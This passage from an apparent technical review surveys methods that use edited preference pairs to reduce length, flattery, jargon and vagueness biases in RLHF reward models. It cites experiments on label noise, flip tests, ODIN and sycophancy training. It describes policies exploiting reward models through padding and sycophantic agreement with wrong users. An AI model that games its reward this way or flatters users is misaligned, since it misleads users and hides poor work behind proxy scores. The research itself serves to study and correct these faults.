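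The filter cannot distinguish a mislabelled pair from a difficult one. When the baseline reward model is right and the label is wrong, the filter treats the disagreement as the model's error and keeps the pair. Suppose 5% of edited pairs have the wrong label, and the baseline is confidently right about which response is better in 70% of pairs, unsure in 25% and confidently wrong in 5%. The filter then discards 70% of the correctly labelled pairs but only 5% of the mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 14%. Mislabelled pairs also have a disproportionate influence on training, because the slope of the loss is steepest where the reward model's scores most strongly contradict the label. Labels are therefore worth checking again after filtering, starting with the pairs where the baseline contradicts the label most confidently.

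A more aggressive method searches directly for the reward model's mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, an algorithm chooses among the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), mainly favouring those that give the lowest reward score. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. To get bad responses that it overrates, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score. They keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of its counterpart in the original pair. They then retrain the reward model on the kept pairs and the original data.

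The retrained reward models were, on average, less affected by added verbosity, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. But these responses are newly generated rather than edited, and their labels depend on which policy wrote them. Pathmanathan and Huang used two language models to measure how often the intended label held, but trained on the generated pairs without another round of human labelling. A search for supposedly good responses with low scores will also find some that are actually bad, so the risk of wrong labels is greater here than with an ordinary filter.

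### What wrong labels do to a reward model

People who check labels can miss errors too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Someone confirming the label on an edited pair might be similarly uncritical, but a checker who sees both responses would probably do better, since the explanation page showed only one.

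In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on human preference data after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between the two responses was more sensitive. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with about 33% for a model with 2 billion.

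The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy changes so little. If the better response wins 88.1% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is 2 points. Randomly swapping 10% of labels lowers the better response's win rate to 80.5% and the gap to 1.42 points, and swapping 30% lowers them to 65.2% and 0.63 points. The better response still scores higher in both cases, so accuracy, which only counts correct rankings, need not change.

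As the labels became less informative, the scores' correlation with length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, though Wu uses different symbols for the two coefficients, so they may not be exactly comparable. Labels swapped half the time contain no information, so the preference for length must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the underlying language model, and accurate labels normally limit it.

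Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their score gap. Most of the signal survived when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps, but almost none did when they had the smallest. This is a problem for difficulty filtering, which keeps close pairs and discards clear ones.

The damage did not show in the reward model's own best-of-N scores. When half its training labels were swapped, the scores of the responses it selected kept rising with N, but the reward model trained on the original labels scored those responses no higher than random ones.

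Wrong labels in edited pairs are probably less random than Wu's, because an editor that misunderstands a kind of prompt is likely to make the same mistake each time. Repeated mistakes in one direction teach the reward model a new preference instead of just weakening the old ones.

### OffsetBias and later methods

OffsetBias was an early method that combined generation, checking, filtering and mixing. Park and colleagues looked for cases where judge models preferred the wrong response, and identified six recurring biases. They then created wrong responses in two ways.

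In the off-topic method, GPT-4 writes a new instruction that resembles the original but asks for something different, checks that the two differ, and answers the new one. This well-written answer is then used as the wrong answer to the original instruction. The correct answer comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. In the other method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a specified kind of fault, such as a false fact or a missing part, and GPT-4 checks that the answer is wrong. Park and colleagues then discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge model trained on ordinary data got right. Checking and filtering together removed about 60% of the generated pairs.

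Training an existing reward model on the new pairs alone could have erased what it had already learned, so Park and colleagues trained a second reward model on the new pairs plus part of the original data, and merged its weights with those of the original model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat prompts (65.1% to 80.7%) and reasoning (86.4% to 90.6%), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. On their own test of 80 handmade cases, the reward model improved in some areas and got worse in others.

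| What the wrong response does | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Is longer | 7 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Answers a question contained in the input text | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Continues the input text | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Gives impressive specifics, such as figures or sources | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Invents input that the user forgot to include | 7 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Repeats familiar knowledge that doesn't fit the instruction | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

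The numbers are small, but the gain on length and the loss on familiar knowledge are both large. Reber and colleagues later measured the same reward model with double rewrites and found that its length bias had improved less than a simple comparison suggested. They also found that training may have taught it to penalise complexity.

One possible reason is that the two responses in an OffsetBias pair usually come from different models. Even the faulty answers are written from the instruction alone, not by altering the correct answer, so the two texts differ in much more than the fault. GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong responses, while various models wrote the correct ones. Park and colleagues think this helps balance other datasets, in which GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses. They also acknowledge that it creates the opposite bias, and recommend using the data only to supplement other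 preference pairs.

Later methods keep the two responses more alike. Srivastava and colleagues alter one quality of an existing response at a time and add tie pairs, and Hong and colleagues change correct solutions into wrong ones. *DynaCF* (2026) uses substitution and normalisation rules, instead of free-form editing by a language model, to change surface cues while preserving a response's main content. Some responses have no valid counterfactual under these rules. Rules should cause fewer accidental changes than a language model, but they are hard to write for a feature like flattery, which has no fixed form.

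Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, add small random changes to the numerical representations of preferred and rejected responses, rather than to their text, and keep the original labels. They prove that a label stays correct if the original score gap is larger than a bound that grows with the size of the changes and with the error in reconstructing the representations. Their method generated pairs 18 times faster than a text-based one, and it produced better reward models when they started from 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Because the changes are random, a developer can't direct them at one feature, and if longer responses usually win in the original pairs, they will usually win in the new ones too.

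## Padding and length-matched edits against the preference for long answers

Policies trained with RLHF tend to write longer responses, which researchers at first largely dismissed as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that this increase in length accounted for much of the apparent progress. They trained policies on three datasets and compared reward scores before and after training within 20-token bins of response length. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in score remained within the bins, and the rest came from the shift to longer responses. The within-bin share was 27% for multi-turn chat and 53% for technical questions.

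They then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses nothing but length:

1 − |length / target length − 1|

Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained against the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did one point better than the reward model. A policy can therefore win more comparisons even if its reward does not measure quality. Length alone does not explain these wins, because the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although these responses averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive responses.

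The labels favour length only moderately. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred responses are slightly longer on average, and length alone does not predict people's choices. Reward models can rely on length much more. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models on pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one 59.8% of the time. The models were 56% to 64% accurate, and three did worse than always picking the longer response. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", accuracy was 58% to 65%, and each model picked the same response as before in at least 88% of pairs.

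One remedy is to balance the training data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. In the chat data, the correlation barely changed (0.67 to 0.62). Balancing changes only the mix of existing pairs, and the two responses in each pair still differ in many ways besides length.

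### Same content or same length

Editing can supply the missing comparisons in two ways. A *content-fixed* edit changes a response's length but not its meaning, for example by adding filler, repeating a point or cutting redundant sentences. A *length-fixed* edit changes the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts, while keeping the response the same length.

In the two-weight model, r = a × quality + b × length, training on pairs with the same content but different lengths, labelled as ties, pulls b towards zero. Pairing a response with an equally long but worse version raises a. Using both kinds of pair helps avoid a reward model whose scores depend on neither length nor quality.

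Several methods, including those of Bharadwaj, Liu, Srivastava and their colleagues, treat length as one shortcut among others. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) address length specifically in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They sorted responses into five length bins, from very short to very long, and selected pairs in which the preferred response was in a longer bin, leaving out pairs four bins apart. They sampled 50,000 of the remaining 225,358 pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed variants. A classifier checked whether the meaning had been kept or changed as intended, and discarded about 1% of the variants.

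### The flip test

The first use of the content-fixed variants is to test whether the reward model favors length. If it scores A above B, but scores B higher once A is shortened to B's length, its original ranking probably depended on length. The invented example below uses the prompt "Why does bread rise?" Quality and length are in arbitrary units, and the scores assume weights of a = 1 and b = 1.

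| Version | Text | Quality | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Bread rises because of yeast. Yeast is a living organism that bakers add to dough. Once the yeast is in the dough, the dough starts to rise, and it is the yeast that makes this happen. Without yeast the dough would not rise, which is why bakers add it." | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles." | 2 | 1 | 3 |
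| A′ (content of A, length of B) | "Bread rises because bakers add yeast, a living organism, and the yeast makes the dough rise." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A″ (length of A, worse content) | "Bread rises because of salt. Salt is a mineral that bakers add to dough. Once the salt is in the dough, the dough starts to rise, and it is the salt that makes this happen. Without salt the dough would not rise, which is why bakers add it." | 0 | 3 | 3 |

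The reward model prefers A to B by 4 to 3. When the variant A′ replaces A, the preference flips to B by 3 to 2. Kim and colleagues made several such variants of both responses in each pair, and flagged the pair as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reference reward model, they flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%.

For flagged pairs, they replaced the original preference for A over B with two kinds of training pair:

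- B is better than A′.
- A is better than A″.

Because A and A′ have the same content, the intended ranking is A″ < A′ = A < B. The researchers kept the 198,778 content-fixed variants that had caused a flip and the 213,699 corresponding length-fixed variants. Removing duplicates left 412,286 training triples, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one.

Both new pairs match in length, so b cancels and the score gap in each is a. Training on them raises the weight on quality until quality outweighs length, but does not directly lower the weight on length. A's lead over B is 2b − a, so B scores higher once a exceeds 2b. Training on a tie between A and A′ would change b directly, but Kim and colleagues exclude ties. A real reward model has more than two weights, so its reliance on length may still change in other ways.

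The new labels are also questionable, because the flip test shows why the reward model preferred A but not which response is better. Suppose A really was the better answer and people preferred it for its content, while the reward model preferred it for its length. The pair would still flip, and the label "B is better than A′" would be wrong. The label repeats the reference model's ranking of A′ and B, without anyone judging the two texts again.

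Flips can also occur because the editor dropped something useful when shortening A, or because the reward model's rankings are unstable under any rewording. Rewriting A at its original length and counting the flips would measure that instability. Two of the length-fixed edits, elaborating on a point and turning figurative language into literal statements, do not necessarily make a response worse, although the training label marks the edited response as worse.

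### Less bias, but not clearly better judgement

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on these triples. They tested it on standard benchmarks and on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In these pairs, people had preferred the much shorter response.

| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, shorter response preferred | 0.50 | 0.249 | 0.493 |
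| RewardBench, average | 0.50 | 0.486 | 0.506 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 0.50 | 0.718 | 0.491 |
| RewardBench 2, average without ties | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.276 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 0.25 | 0.364 | 0.461 |

The original reward model picked the longer response in three quarters of the Arena pairs. The fine-tuned model picked it in about half, which is a large reduction in bias, but choosing at random would give the same result. The averages on both versions of RewardBench were also close to chance before and after fine-tuning. On ordinary chat, the fine-tuned model lost the original's ability to pick the better response, perhaps because length had been a useful clue there. The gain in factuality is the best sign of improved judgement.

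The shorter response is always correct in the Arena test, so a reward model that always favoured short responses would get a perfect score. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem in their own test set by having GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once so that the preferred response is shorter and once so that it is longer.

The policies give a more favourable picture. The table shows their results on AlpacaEval against Llama-2-7B-chat.

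| Source of reward | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| Original reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| Reward model trained on edited pairs | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

A reward model with near-chance accuracy thus seems to have produced a much better policy. The metric partly explains this. The uncorrected win rate rose by only 4 points and the length-controlled rate by 18, so most of the gain depends on how much credit the correction gives for brevity. Still, a slightly higher win rate with responses about half as long is an improvement for most readers.

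The reward may also have helped without identifying better answers. The starting policy already wrote long responses, so if the new reward no longer favoured length, PPO could remove filler while the KL penalty kept the rest of its behaviour intact. This would resemble the result on WebGPT, where a formula based only on length produced nearly the same win rate as a learned reward model.

A third possibility is that the reward model works better on the policy's own samples than on benchmark pairs. Two samples from a small policy may differ in obvious ways, such as whether one invents facts, and the factuality score suggests that the reward model got better at detecting invented facts. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict PPO results poorly, which is consistent with this explanation.

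Training another policy with a length-only reward whose target matches the shorter average could separate these explanations. If that policy also reached a length-controlled win rate of around 37%, the edited pairs would have done little besides shorten the answers. Training separate reward models on the content-fixed and length-fixed pairs would show which kind matters more.

### Removing length without editing responses

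*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two outputs, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their sum, so that together they must explain the preference labels, and adds the term

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

This term is lowest when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. Developers then discard the length head and use only Q for reinforcement learning.

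In the original experiments, the correlation between Q and length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The picture changes when the test pairs are split by length:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response is preferred | Accuracy when the shorter response is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The longer response was preferred in 66% of these pairs. Together, the figures imply that the baseline scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN thus still clearly favored longer responses, despite the near-zero correlation. The correlation pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection and preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Bias After Another* that removing a length effect measured across prompts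 may not remove it among responses to the same prompt.

In ODIN's original tests, however, eight students compared responses of similar length and preferred those of ODIN-trained policies to those of policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. In Kim and colleagues' reimplementation, the ODIN-trained policy gave even shorter responses than their own policy, with an average length of 1,026, but its length-controlled win rate was only 12.19%. Brevity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 37.18%, although the reimplementation used a different base model and may not show ODIN at its best.

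Cai and colleagues edit the prompt and leave the response alone. In the bread example, response B has 18 words. It fits "Why does bread rise?" better than "Why does bread rise? Answer in 10 words or fewer." The reward model therefore learns from a preferred response that

r(original prompt, response) > r(prompt with a limit the response breaks, response)

For a rejected response, they add a length limit that it meets and train the model to score it higher with the limit than without. Both sides of the comparison contain the same text, so its length and other surface features cancel in the two-weight model, and training does not directly change b. The method relies on the hypothesis that a model that learns to handle length as an explicit instruction will stop confusing it with quality.

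A simpler version that added length limits to ordinary pairs of different responses did not work well. The reward models quickly learned to check the limit, but their accuracy on quality rose only briefly and then declined. With the response-conditioned pairs, Cai and colleagues report better reward models than with ODIN across several model families, as well as policies with higher win rates and shorter responses. The method needs no editor model, since a program can count words and write the limits. Applying it to flattery or vagueness would require a judge to decide whether a response meets the instruction.

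Another alternative is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead of assuming that every extra word adds the same amount to the score. A curve is more flexible, but it still requires determining how much of the rise in score with length reflects better quality.

### When a longer answer is better

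Longer responses often contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split the win rate given by language-model judges into desirability, which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. In their experiments, length affected the judges' preferences through information mass. If that also holds for reward models, padding and useful detail need different treatment even when they add the same number of words.

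An editor shortening a response can easily mistake content for filler. Suppose a response about a painkiller gives the usual dose, then warns people with liver disease to take less. An editor asked for the main point may cut the warning and think the answer is the same. It would be wrong to label the shortened version equal to or better than the original. Edits meant to change length but not content are therefore safer when they add filler than when they remove text.

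*DynaCF* shortens the preferred response only when that response is substantially longer than the rejected one. In structured domains such as mathematics, it also discards any shortened version that loses a number from the original. If no valid version remains, the original pair keeps its normal weight in training. The number check would catch a missing dose, but not a missing warning written in words.

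Some reward models are now biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then had a language model make the correct answers more verbose. The correct answers averaged 171 words before this edit and 477 after it, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model favoured verbose answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised them and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one.

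Fein and colleagues corrected this with edited text but without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of the verbose answers and of the concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from each representation h before computing the score:

h − (p · h)p

This greatly reduced the length effect, whether the model had favoured or penalised verbosity, without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. Finding the direction requires only concise and verbose versions of correct answers, so the edits avoid the uncertain labels of the flip test.

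Making responses shorter can also introduce a new fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy with a penalty proportional to response length. The responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the problem. A shortening edit that routinely removes expressions of doubt could plausibly teach a reward model to prefer confident responses. Kim and colleagues report their policies' lengths and win rates, but no measure of confidence.

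### Long reasoning

Length is harder to judge when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, because a repeated calculation may be filler or a useful check. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a test of difficult chat prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards within each group of responses kept the average at 1,178, while the test score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. During training the responses first grew longer and then shrank, perhaps because the extra reasoning was necessary for improvement but some of it later became unnecessary. A reward model that had learned to penalise length might have prevented the initial growth.

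Reward models that score individual steps also have a length bias. *CoLD* (2025) corrects it by subtracting a length penalty and a second network's estimate of how much of the score is due to length. Yang and colleagues test whole solutions in mathematics and report that their reward model's average score varies little with length (standard deviation 0.03 across groups of preferred responses). But harder problems often need longer solutions, so this comparison mixes the effects of length and difficulty.

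Edits that change a solution's length but not its content would allow a cleaner comparison, with the same solution to the same problem at two lengths. However, it is hard to decide what counts as the same solution. A program can confirm that a shortened solution still reaches the right answer, but not that the remaining steps justify it. If the editor removes a necessary step and the pair is labeled "equal", the reward model learns to accept a gap in the argument.

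## Edits for flattery, jargon, vagueness and formatting

A program can count words, but it can't reliably measure flattery or vagueness. A developer who wants edited pairs for such features has to let a language model add them and ask people whether they matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried one recipe on five features, so their results show where it works and where it doesn't:

- Length: the edit adds words but little information.
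- Structure: it turns prose into a list.
- Jargon: it replaces plain words with technical ones, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure.
- Sycophancy: it praises the user or echoes the user's view.
- Vagueness: it replaces a few specific claims with many general ones.

### Skew and miscalibration

The test set has 100 pairs for each feature. GPT-4o wrote the pairs using the double-rewriting method, with one version showing more of the feature and the other less. The sycophancy questions all express an opinion ("Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"), which gives the response something to agree with. The vagueness questions are about language-processing research. Three judges compared each pair, and their majority view counted as the human preference. The judges were three of the paper's authors for vagueness and paid online participants for the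 other four features.

Two measures compare a reward model with these judgements:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model scores the amplified version higher.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The ideal skew is the human rate, which need not be 50%. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%, while four reward models averaged 60.1% for length and 47.5% for jargon. The models' rough indifference to jargon was a fault, because people usually preferred the version with less. A model can also match the human rate but disagree with people on individual pairs. If people and a reward model each prefer the flattering version in half the pairs, but their choices are unrelated, the skew is ideal and the miscalibration is 50%.

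Across the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences. The training data may partly explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Readers of the controlled pairs mostly rejected jargon, so its small advantage in the training data may have come from something that accompanies technical terms, such as expertise.

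### A true label that still teaches a penalty

To make training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues start from human-labelled pairs in which neither response shows the feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add it, and the reward model learns to score the original chosen response above the rewritten one. An invented example for the prompt "I think houseplants clean the air. Do they?" looks like this:

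| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen by a person | "Only slightly. Opening a window does far more than any plants that would fit in the room." |
| Rejected by a person | "Plants absorb some chemicals from the air." |
| Rejected, with flattery added | "What a perceptive observation! Plants absorb some chemicals from the air." |

The new pair consists of the first and third texts. Its label is fairly safe because a person has already judged the first text better than the second, so the label is false only if the flattery outweighs that difference. Labelling the third text worse than the second would be riskier, because there would be no such margin and readers were about evenly split on flattery.

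A correct label can still teach too large a penalty, as labelling padded copies "worse" did in the two-weight example. If a is again the weight on quality, f is the weight on flattery, and the chosen response leads by one unit of quality, then the score gap is a − f, because only the rejected response contains flattery. The loss therefore keeps falling as f drops below zero. With a = 2, the slope of the loss with respect to f is 0.269 at f = 1, 0.119 at f = 0 and 0.047 at f = −1. The slope shrinks but stays positive, and the edited pairs include none in which the flattering response is better.

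A second pair would supply the missing case by adding the same flattery to the chosen response, leaving the rejected one plain, and keeping the label. The gap for this pair is a + f, and the combined loss on the two pairs is lowest at f = 0.

An experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) supports this reasoning. The researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." into one response in many training pairs and varied how often that response was the preferred one. They then tested the reward models on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. The table shows the results for an ordinary reward model at the highest level of contamination.

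| How often the phrase was in the preferred response | Accuracy, unaltered pairs | Accuracy, phrase added to the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

When the phrase was in the preferred response 30% of the time, it came to count against a response, which made the worse one easier to reject. At 70%, it counted in a response's favor, and at 50% it made little difference. In the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the added feature is in the preferred response 0% of the time.

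### Results for each feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per feature, and added 250 examples from real conversations for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
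|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (40.6% to 44.4%) | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (12.6% to 17.3%) | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Suppose every changed preference moved from the amplified version to the plainer one. Then, for jargon, 25.8 points of movement and 17.1 points of improvement mean that about 83% of the moves agreed with the human majority. For length, the figure is 61%. A blanket penalty would do about as well, since readers preferred the plainer version in 79% of the jargon pairs and 66% of the length pairs. The reward models may have learned to penalize these features without learning when readers dislike them.

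Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred flattery less often than people did, and structure about as often, so reducing these preferences moved the models away from the human rate. This explanation fits how the training pairs were built, but the intervals for both features include zero, so the increases could also be noise.

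Varying the number of edited pairs would help separate the two explanations. If overcorrection is the cause, miscalibration for structure should get worse with every increase. Miscalibration for jargon should improve at first and then get worse, because the skew for jargon has already fallen to about 22%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Adding mirror-image pairs should prevent the damage. Fine-tuning another group of reward models on the same number of unedited pairs would show whether any extra training has a similar effect.

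More test pairs alone might not resolve the question for flattery, because the three judges barely agreed about it. The reported agreement implies that they were unanimous in about 22% of the flattery pairs, whereas three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. The editor's instructions were to avoid excessive flattery, and people may not share a preference about such mild flattery. For vagueness, the judges were unanimous in about 57% of pairs, but their judgements reflect the taste of three researchers.

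Language models used as judges had a much clearer bias towards flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a judge to check edited pairs could let flattery through. Optimising against a reward model with low skew can also still increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the policy's highest-scoring responses. Skew doesn't measure that overrepresentation because it only averages over pairs.

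The recipe can handle several features at once. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Finding the features automatically

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of training pair but doesn't choose the features in advance. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To test an explanation, an editor adds the named feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one reward model, this produced six suspect features, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. GPT-4o then added these features to rejected responses, and a filter removed pairs in which the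 chosen response was no longer clearly better.

They also fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, a comparison that Bharadwaj and colleagues did not make. The table gives scores on the sycophancy part of a test for reward-model exploits.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 68.57 | 66.19 | 72.38 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 77.62 | 72.38 | 78.57 |
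| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 79.52 | 76.19 | 77.14 |

Training on ordinary data lowered all three reward models' scores on this part. Training on edited pairs gave better scores than ordinary data each time, but the Skywork model, which started strongest, still finished below its original score.

One of the six features is an added confidence range, such as "80–90%". Penalising made-up ranges is reasonable, but an honest statement of uncertainty looks the same. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalise uncertainty. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. Pairs that always put the confidence range in the worse response could strengthen this penalty.

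### When agreement is correct

An editor can pad a response without reading the prompt, but has to know what the user said to tell whether "Yes, you are right" is flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes *sycophantic agreement* with a false claim from *genuine agreement* with a true one, and treats exaggerated praise of the user as a separate behaviour. Praise often depends on the prompt too. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of something the user contributed, so an editor has to know how good a user's essay is to tell whether calling it brilliant is flattery. Flattery may not use flattering words, and in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) also count responses that protect the user's self-image or affirm beliefs the user never stated.

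Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models preferred responses that agreed with the user's suggestion, using only questions that each model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The models preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested a wrong answer, and in 60% to 99.6% when the user suggested the right one. Removing a single direction from the models' internal representations had reduced length bias, but here it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. Training on edited pairs in which the worse response is always the one that agrees also risks reducing agreement with users who are right.

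An early solution was to vary the user's opinion independently of the truth. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built true and false claims from 17 public datasets, such as the claim that a film review is positive. They added a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, so that agreeing with the professor was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and trained the policy to answer correctly. This method edits the prompt and trains the policy directly, without a reward model.

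It also requires a policy that can already classify the claims as true or false. Otherwise, the correct answers follow no pattern the policy can learn, and it may learn to answer randomly whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every claim that the policy got wrong when no opinion was attached. After training, the policies repeated users' opinions on questions without a correct answer 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger ones also almost always rejected obviously false sums, even when the user endorsed them, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because its answers about which claims were true had been random.

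Later work confirms the need for examples where the user is right as well as examples where the user is wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training a model only to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems taught it to confirm wrong answers too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses preference pairs that favor disagreement when the user is wrong and agreement when the user is right, to keep the model from always disagreeing. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains the policy to repeat its own answer to a neutral question when a wrong opinion is attached to that question. Generating fresh answers with the current policy avoids teaching it the habits of an older, weaker model.

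Even balanced data may not be enough to reduce sycophancy while preserving justified corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving up a correct answer under pressure alone from correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence. They trained four policies with DPO on pairs that reward standing firm. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often, but its rate of justified corrections fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when it came as the user's own claim. When they added pairs that reward justified corrections, the rate of giving in still fell by 26.4 points, and justified corrections rose by 0.9 and 9.7 points respectively. But across the four policies and four datasets, training on both kinds of pairs failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of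 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one without changing the other.

These experiments trained policies directly, so the size of the effect in a reward model is unknown. A developer could measure it with a test from *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025). The test takes questions the model got wrong, has the user tentatively suggest the right answer, and counts how often the model accepts it.

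### Formatting and very small sets of pairs

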